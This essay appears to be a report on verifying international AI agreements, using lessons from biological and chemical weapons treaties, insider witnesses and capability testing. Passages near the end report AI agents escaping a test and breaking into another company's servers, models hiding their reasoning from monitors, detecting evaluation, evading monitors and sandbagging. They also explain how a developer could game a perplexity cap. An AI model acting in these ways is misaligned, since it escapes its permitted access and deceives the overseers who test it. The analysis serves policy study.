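The members opened talks in 1995 on a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would legally bind those who joined it. In March 1997 the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which conducted the talks, reported that even the structure of the document still needed more discussion. According to Harris, European and moderate non-aligned countries wanted declarations and inspections, China and others wanted technical aid and an end to export controls, and Russia tried to narrow the definition of banned activity. The Clinton White House favoured binding transparency measures, but US government departments wanted to protect defence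 research and the drug industry.

The 2001 draft would have made states declare their defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and many vaccine plants. A new inspectorate would have visited declared sites and investigated suspicious ones at short notice.

On 25 July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the protocol. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not make cheating easier to detect or do much to deter it, would put defence and business secrets at risk, and could weaken export controls. Harris adds that the new administration's officials disliked arms control in general and verification of the convention in particular.

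The objections that inspections would reveal too much and find too little are compatible, because visits to declared sites would mostly expose the secrets of honest companies, while a violator could work at an undeclared site. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to learn how easily someone else could. The plant made only harmless bacteria, but it would have been embarrassing to declare, and it supported Mahley's argument that a violator's plant could be small and ordinary.

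Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* reports that the Obama administration reviewed the question in 2009 and reached the same conclusion as its predecessor, that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification. For more than a decade after 2001, the members held yearly discussions of subjects such as laboratory safety, which Harris says had few tangible results.

### The working group since 2022

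In 2022 the members agreed to put verification back on the agenda. They created a working group with a mandate to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The group hoped to finish in December 2025 but by then had agreed on only about half of its draft. Guthrie (2025), who has reported on the convention's meetings for two decades, describes a week of repetitive argument. The members' annual meeting then lasted one day instead of three because Russia objected to the rules on observers, as it had in the two previous years.

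The draft recommends two advisory bodies, one on science and one on international assistance, and a further working group on compliance and verification. By February 2026 nobody opposed creating the working group, but members disagreed about what it might discuss. The United States wanted to confine it to the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty. They also disagreed about whether all verification measures must be legally binding. China has called for a binding protocol, whereas American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding" again in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

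The August session came close to agreement on the topics the new group would discuss. A United Nations transcript records a compromise covering prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. By the end of the session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. The talks were less advanced than that figure suggests, because any member may withdraw its consent to every paragraph if the whole document fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process risked "imploding".

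Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the last session opened on 7 December 2026 and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree the report that week. Even if they did, a conference in 2027 would have to approve the new group, which would meet for 20 days a year and report to the next conference in 2032. CBW Events expects substantive negotiations only after that, so inspectors would still be years away. A compute threshold designed for today's algorithms would be useless long before such a process finished.

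### The American proposal for an AI verifier

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised delegates, because the United States had opposed a verification protocol for 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

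No plan followed. The United States published no fact sheet and submitted no working paper, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an observer with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings. It held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. On verification itself, he said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. CBW Events' daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions record no further American proposal for such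 a system.

Some of DiNanno's suggestions could be useful. Software that compares trade records across many countries might have flagged Iraq's growth medium years earlier. But UNSCOM had to obtain those records before it could analyse them, and governments would not have to hand over records just because the software was better. Guthrie also raises the question of whether governments would trust a shared system. They may fear that one trained on classified information would leak it, and they would have little reason to accept an accusation if nobody could see how the system reached it.

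### How unusual the convention is

Weak oversight is common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they only consult each other. The lowest level, with no oversight, contains nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

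The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it counts every agreement equally, whatever its importance. An agreement without formal oversight may still be easy to check, as Vaynman and Volpe found for limits on warships. But the biological convention has no inspectors, and its members cannot see a violation from outside.

The lack of new verified agreements since the 1990s is harder to dismiss. Wan and colleagues think that strong verification needs a degree of trust between rivals who both feel vulnerable, a combination that existed briefly around the end of the Cold War. They recommend that willing states go ahead without the major powers, as they did when they banned cluster munitions. That treaty has 111 members, but the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The same approach might help a ban on autonomous weapons, but an agreement on frontier AI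 without the United States and China would leave out most of the important developers.

### A norm, or a rule for the honest

Supporters of the convention argue that a ban can work without inspectors because it makes the weapons illegitimate, gives governments a reason to pass criminal laws, and lets them accuse a violator of breaking a promise. CBW Events observes that biological weapons never spread as widely as commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. Membership has grown from 165 states in 2011 to 184 in 2022 and 189 now.

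Critics reply that the Convention restrains only states that would have given up biological weapons without it. Fluegel describes it as essentially a gentleman's agreement. The United States destroyed its stocks in the early 1970s, while the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, expanded its programme.

The record partly supports each side. In the late 1980s American officials said that the number of countries with biological weapons programmes had risen from four to ten since the treaty was completed. Harris lists the ten as the Soviet Union, China, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Africa, Syria and Taiwan. Later evidence confirmed the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, although Iraq had signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1991. When Libya opened its weapons sites after 2003, American and British experts found little sign of a biological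 programme. Most of the other cases remain disputed.

The treaty's own procedures exposed none of the three confirmed programmes. Defectors revealed the Soviet one, inspectors uncovered Iraq's using powers imposed after its defeat in war, and South Africans investigated their own after apartheid ended. The treaty has not settled current accusations either. A US official, in remarks published by the National Defense University, said that Russia showed no sign of ever having ended the Soviet programme. Russia denies this and makes its own accusations against the United States. The right to accuse is less useful because any government, honest or not, can use it without proof.

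Three confirmed violators in half a century is still a small number, given that dozens of countries could have used the technology. The treaty is only part of the reason, because biological weapons also act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side, and add little for a state with nuclear weapons. The convention probably helped most where governments were only mildly interested in the weapons, and it did little to stop those that badly wanted them.

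This suggests a way to judge an unverified AI agreement. Suppose the ban is worth B to a state when others keep it, the chance that a rival secretly cheats is c, and L is the extra harm the state would suffer from having kept its own promise in that case. It has reason to keep the promise only if

(1 − c)B > cL.

For the United States in 1972, L seemed small, because officials saw little use for germ weapons and relied on nuclear ones to deter an attack. A promise not to use AI to design biological weapons would be similar, because a state would give up little by keeping it, and its own designs would not protect it from a rival's. Such a ban would be worth having even if inspectors could not enforce it.

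L would be much larger for a limit on frontier training, because a state that stopped while its rival continued might fall behind for good. If L were ten times B, even a 10 per cent chance of secret cheating would make the promise a bad bet. But governments can check that limit by other means as long as frontier training needs huge clusters. The hardest agreement to keep would cover a capability that is both cheap to develop and valuable to have, such as AI that can break into a rival's military networks. Each side would have a strong reason to cheat and, as with biological weapons, little chance of detecting whether the other had.

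## Insiders, interviews and intelligence

The largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention came to light because two senior scientists left the Soviet programme and described it to foreign governments. Someone who has worked on a secret project can report it even if the site is too small for satellite searches to find. Detection through human sources depends instead on how many people know about the project and whether any of them are able and willing to talk.

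### The Soviet biological programme

In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began to greatly expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary vaccines and drugs and could pass as civilian. In the 1980s Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and estimates for the whole programme, including military laboratories, reach 60,000 or more. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to start.

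In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he contacted British diplomats, who got him to London. His account suggested that the Soviet biological weapons programme was about ten times as large as Western agencies had thought. Tens of thousands of people had kept it largely secret for 16 years. Most of them knew only their own part of the work, and few could travel abroad. Many also believed that the United States had a secret programme of its own.

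Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's account secret and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes, where the managers denied any work on weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a researcher let slip to the British inspector David Kelly that staff were working with smallpox, which the World Health Organization had confined to one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta. The managers contradicted the researcher, and the visitors had no power to search further.

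Kanatzhan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined a return visit to the United States that December. He had expected to see an active weapons programme but found sites that had clearly been unused for years. In 1992 he moved to the United States, where he became known as Ken Alibek. He could describe all of Biopreparat, whereas Pasechnik had known his own institute best. Specialists still dispute some of Alibek's later claims, such as those about combining smallpox with other viruses.

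President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. That September Russia, Britain and the United States issued a trilateral statement that allowed visits to non-military biological sites at any time, with military sites to follow. British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in the West, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The three governments could not agree on terms for the military visits, and the process gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The defectors had shown that the programme existed, but nobody could establish that all of it had ended.

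Kazakhstan's new government, by contrast, let American officials into the Stepnogorsk plant in 1995, and the United States later paid to dismantle it. Alibek had once run the plant, so the officials could compare the building with his description.

### Reporting channels and interviews for AI staff

Three of the six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who would notice a violation.

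| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declaration of a project | Its researchers, the officials who approved it, and anyone who forged the records |
| Secret work on declared chips | The same people, plus the cluster's operators |
| An undeclared site | All of these, plus builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants |

An employee whose office has cameras and whose computer may contain spyware cannot safely report anything online. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the host regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host could not tell who had reported something.

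In the building, employees could use a supervised computer to read their employer's declarations about their own work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but would not see the screen. The verifier would take only a hash of the file, to confirm that the employer had made the same declaration elsewhere. Even employees who don't know that they are part of a violation could help expose it this way. For example, a technician who kept 4,000 chips running throughout March could contradict a declaration that they were switched off.

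In interviews, inspectors would look for contradictions between the accounts of people who had rehearsed the same story. Both sides would agree beforehand on which questions inspectors could ask, and staff could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

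The host could send impostors to interviews or leave out the people who knew most. The verifier could check names against published papers and test whether interviewees had the knowledge their jobs required. Interviewing every employee would be impractical at the largest suppliers, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000.

Money might persuade more people to talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips, and paid about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after a tip has been independently confirmed.

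The prospect of asylum also tempts informants to make false claims. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany, invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. In February 2003 the United States presented his story to the UN Security Council as part of its case for war.

Researchers disagree about how well these methods would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their reliability unclear, because a state could restrict a violation to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. The Soviet case supports the more cautious view, because insiders exposed the programme only after a delay that would make an AI agreement useless.

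### Restricting research and following researchers

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would limit research as well as computing power. It would restrict work on more efficient or more capable general-purpose AI, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

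An algorithm may fit on a page, so verifying such a ban means watching the people who could invent one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. Governments could keep track of a few thousand people, but not the millions who have some technical knowledge of AI.

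The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields. Officials would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in organisations that could easily switch to banned research. If a well-known researcher stopped publishing and took a job with an unnamed employer, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

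Governments could also give researchers a reason to stay in civilian work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that other governments would find them harder to recruit.

The draft would permit medium-sized training runs only if they used approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be another clue that someone had done banned research.

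A research ban is hard to define, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. A ban would also remove some of the evidence that verifiers need, because a researcher's silence is no longer suspicious if nobody in the field may publish. A state could also train new researchers unknown to foreign governments. Scher and colleagues concede that a small effort with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice.

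### What a host can do to witnesses

Under MIRI's draft, a researcher's home government could oversee the interviews. This might protect the researcher from foreign officials who wanted trade secrets, but it would also let the government hear every answer. Private visits like those Baker and colleagues propose would avoid that problem.

Inspections in Iraq showed how much a government's presence matters in interviews. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted the inspectors' terms. Others wanted a witness or a tape recorder, so that they could prove to their government that they had revealed nothing. Iraq had probably destroyed its stockpiles years earlier, so people may have refused more because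 they feared the government than because they knew of a violation, but inspectors could not have told which.

That fear was reasonable. Hussein Kamel fled Iraq in 1995, which prompted the government to disclose more of its biological weapons programme. He returned the next year and was killed within days. Democracies also punish people who reveal military secrets. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons work to The Sunday Times in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

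MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against witnesses and their families, cancel any contract that stopped witnesses from reporting violations, and require governments to offer them asylum. Mistreating a witness would itself violate the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards agreements contain no such protection. A 1949 American law set a precedent for offering asylum by letting the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families.

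Asylum helps only people who can leave. The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. A government already breaking the treaty in secret might also ignore the rule against retaliation.

Existing laws protect a narrower kind of reporting:

- In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.
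- In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier AI developers whose jobs involve managing serious safety risks. They may report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. Congress was still debating a federal AI safety law that September.
- China has no general whistleblower statute. Several laws let people report violations to the authorities, but the counter-espionage law, which China broadened in 2023, can treat giving foreigners data related to national security as spying.

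These laws mostly direct reports to the witness's own authorities. That works when a company is hiding something from its government, but not when the government itself runs the secret project. An official who gave military secrets to a foreign inspector would probably commit a crime in any of these places. Before asking anyone to testify, the parties to an AI agreement would have to change their secrecy laws so that staff could legally report specified violations to the inspectorate.

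### Intelligence agencies

Spying does not require the host's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as with Fordow. They would leave spying to governments, because states would be reluctant to let an international inspectorate recruit agents on their territory. Smaller countries could rely partly on the rivalry between the United States and China, since each would want to expose the other's violations.

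Under MIRI's draft, the inspectorate would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, and each would reach its own judgement. But an intelligence agency might be unable to share evidence from an informant without exposing that person. Other countries would then have to trust the accusation without seeing the evidence, and after Curveball they would have good reason to hesitate.

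### Disclosures from AI companies in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

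No satellite or power meter could have revealed those test results. The disclosures also support one of Scher and colleagues' arguments for whistleblowing, that people working on a dangerous project may fear it themselves. In September a researcher named Coxon had left Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

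These people, however, worked for private companies in a country with a free press. Staff at a secret military laboratory would face much greater risks for saying the same things. The disclosures also mostly described general dangers, whereas a verifier would need a location, a date or a file.

Employees of private companies also risk dismissal. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

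Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it, and that they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

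The public evidence does not show who is right. If Korbak's account of the reason is accurate, employees who deal with an evaluator are not guaranteed protection, even when the evaluator has an official role. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer and the verifier agree in advance on what staff may disclose. Such a rule would protect employees who followed it and give the employer clear grounds to act against those who broke it.

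### How automation reduces the number of witnesses

If AI agents do more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If GPT-4 had needed only an eighth of its 287 contributors, it would have taken about 36 people. This is only an illustration, because the amount of code is a poor measure of research, and companies can use the extra output to attempt more instead of employing fewer people.

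Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Anthropic says AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

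The 88 per cent figure is less reassuring for verification than it looks, because one person can steer many changes. Suppose a project makes 400 code changes a day and 352 of them need a human. If each engineer can handle 10, the project needs 36 engineers. If each can handle 50, it needs only eight, although humans are still involved in 88 per cent of the changes. An inspector would want to know how many people understand the project, and companies do not usually publish that.

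Construction, machine repair and site security will take longer to automate, and Baker and colleagues expect leaders and human overseers to remain too. But an electrician may know that a building contains AI chips without knowing what they compute. Such a witness could expose an unregistered site, but not a banned use of the chips.

AI agents could also serve as witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could have that training removed, but whoever removed it would be another potential human witness. With an open-weight model, however, one person could remove it alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that existing systems could probably be trained to follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that this might be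 extremely difficult with more capable ones. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it, so a verifier could not rely on such a model's reports alone.

### Scattered chips and small teams

A project spread over many sites needs more accomplices. If a violator divided 10,000 chips among 100 rented buildings, satellite images and electricity records would probably miss the 100 chips in each. But if each building needed three people to install and maintain the equipment, 300 people would know about part of the operation, along with landlords and suppliers. One of them could give inspectors an address and tell them what to look for, which would make a challenge inspection far more likely to succeed.

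A project that needs 240 chips could put them in one room and employ five people the state chose for their loyalty. Inspectors might have nobody to interview, and an intelligence agency would have few people to recruit.

If an agreement covers the most advanced AI at any given time, human sources should remain useful as long as the largest projects employ hundreds of researchers and construction workers. If it covers a fixed level of capability, they may remain useful even after the hardware has become too scattered for satellites to find. They become much less useful once a handful of people can direct the AI agents and maintain the chips.

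## Testing systems and investigating their use

Inspectors may find no site or witness if a secret project has five loyal employees. They may still be able to test the finished system or investigate after someone has used it. Neither approach depends on how many chips the developer had. The OPCW has long experience of investigating chemical weapons use, most of it from Syria.

### Gaps in Syria's declaration

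Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared 27 production facilities and a stock of chemicals, and other countries helped remove the chemicals in 2014. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared facilities, and the removed chemicals have also been destroyed.

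The inspectors also compared the declaration with what they found on site. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) describes a site that Syria said had never made weapons, where samples and other evidence pointed to work on nerve agents. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that by September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times and 20 questions remained open. In April of that year, the treaty's members had suspended some of Syria's rights, a penalty they had never used before, and Syria responded by cooperating even less.

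The samples showed that the declaration was false, but they could not show everything it left out. A trace of nerve agent in a pipe is evidence that someone worked with it there, but does not reveal how much they made or where it went.

### Who carried out the attacks

From 2014 an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated reported attacks. It could conclude that a chemical weapon had been used, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint UN and OPCW team could name attackers until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted to create an Investigation and Identification Team inside the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* covers one of the team's five reports.

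| Attack | Report | Delay | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | April 2020 | 3 years | Syrian government |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | April 2021 | 3.2 years | Syrian government |
| Douma, April 2018 | January 2023 | 4.8 years | Syrian government |
| Marea, September 2015 | February 2024 | 8.5 years | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | January 2026 | 9.3 years | Syrian government |

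Part of the delay arose because the team did not start work until June 2019.

In the Kafr Zeita case, the OPCW (2026) concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a cave system near a hospital, injuring at least 35 people. To find out where the helicopter came from, investigators listed 13 airbases within range. They ruled out six held by opposition forces, who flew no manned aircraft, and Aleppo's airport, which was unsuitable for such an operation. Satellite images showed helicopters of the right type at only four of the remaining six, and witnesses, former pilots and military experts helped narrow those down to Hama. The investigators could not establish who had given the order.

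The OPCW had kept the remains of the cylinder since April 2017. It documents every transfer of such evidence in a record called the chain of custody. Without that record, an accused government could say that somebody had swapped or contaminated the samples.

The OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands checks each sample's code and seal, splits the sample, and sends portions to two designated laboratories, which are outside laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. Each also receives a positive control, which contains a chemical the analysts should find, and a negative control, which does not. If a laboratory gets either control wrong, its other results may be unreliable. If each laboratory wrongly reported a chemical in 1 per cent of clean samples, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same sample in an average of 1 in 10,000 clean samples.

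To assess whether someone could have staged the Kafr Zeita attack, analysts measured chloride in the corrosion inside the cylinder, looked for a marker that chlorine leaves in paint, and examined the loss of zinc from the brass valve. The team also reviewed 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. It found no reliable evidence of staging, and the Syrian government of the time supplied none.

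The team has no power to demand evidence. It applies a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. Only the treaty's member states can decide that a government broke the treaty.

None of these precautions satisfied Russia. In June 2026 its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others must check its latest findings, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September Russia accused OPCW staff of dragging out the Syrian case for more than ten years to keep pressure on Syria. Careful laboratory work can resolve doubts about the evidence, but it is much less useful when a government rejects the investigators themselves. AI investigators would probably meet the same objection.

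### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons under a mechanism the General Assembly created in 1987. Any UN member may request an investigation, and the Secretary-General can start one without a Security Council vote. He has no permanent team of inspectors for this, so he calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

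In 2013 this arrangement produced a result far sooner than the later attribution work did. Syria had asked for an investigation of an earlier attack, and the UN team reached Damascus on 18 August, three days before the attack on Ghouta. The team collected blood, soil and pieces of rockets, and on 16 September it reported clear evidence of sarin. It had no mandate to name the attacker, but it published the directions from which some of the rockets had come, and outside analysts used these to argue about the launch site.

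The team was fast partly because it was already in the city. A similar mechanism for AI would need experts and laboratories that governments had agreed on before an incident. The incident channel between the United States and China does not provide them.

### The Syrian file in 2026

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor opened Syria to the OPCW. By June 2026 the new authorities had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) reports that the undeclared munitions inspectors found in May 2026 included bombs and rockets of types used in earlier attacks.

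In June Syria declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and two storage sites. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July with Russia's support (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under OPCW verification since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

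The inspectors may never complete the inventory. In May, 19 of the 26 questions they had raised since 2014 were still open. Syria was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and Israeli aircraft had bombed some of the old weapons sites. Flatoff (2026) reported in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubted that a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

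Even so, bombs and documents survived for more than 12 years, until a government was willing to show them to inspectors. The developer of a banned AI system could delete every copy it held long before that.

### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

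Unlike a compute threshold, a capability limit would still apply if better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with a hundredth of the chips.

The proposal's suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester runs the model through a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

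perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were picking at random from four words each time. Models predict pieces of words, so a fair comparison has to correct for how each model divides up the text. A verifier could calculate perplexity with little computation, using unpublished text and without seeing the model's weights.

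Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the method used in reasoning training.

The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 shows why the first objection matters. Reasoning training greatly improved answers to hard science questions, and a developer can use it without making a model better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different capabilities. A cap on perplexity would also give developers a reason to focus on training that does not lower perplexity.

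Gaming the test is easy because a developer under a cap wants a bad score. The developer could mix the model's predictions half and half with random guesses from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. This would cut the probability of each correct word by about half and roughly double the perplexity. But the model's ranking of the possible words would not change, and the developer could remove the random guesses after the test.

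Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and others found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted text better than humans did. Governments would have to decide separately what level of perplexity indicates a dangerous lead over human ability.

For a fixed danger, verifiers could test directly for the ability in question, such as breaking into a computer network. Success would be close to proof that the model has the ability, but failure would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another tester with better instructions or tools might get a different result. An agreement that caps capability relies mostly on failures, since each developer would be trying to show what its model cannot do.

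### What tests leave out

Testers can examine only the models they are given, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. A state that trained a banned model in secret would not submit it, and could submit a weaker one instead. At declared sites, inspectors could detect a substitution by comparing a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the weights in use, but this would not detect a model running on hidden chips.

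If frontier training still needs huge clusters, inspectors can at least work out who should be submitting models for testing. If a fixed level of capability takes 240 chips to train, there could be thousands of possible developers. Testing each model might take few resources, but inspectors would first have to learn that it existed.

A model may also gain abilities after its test, through further training or new tools, and several models working together may do things that none can do alone. Harack and colleagues list such combinations of models among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation, along with "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could.

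In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants checks to continue after release, with tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong also argues that the United States and China should jointly design tests that third parties can repeat. China has little reason to trust standards that American institutions wrote for American companies, and Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider has verified.

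An AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, whereas sarin gives the same reading in a laboratory as in a street. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

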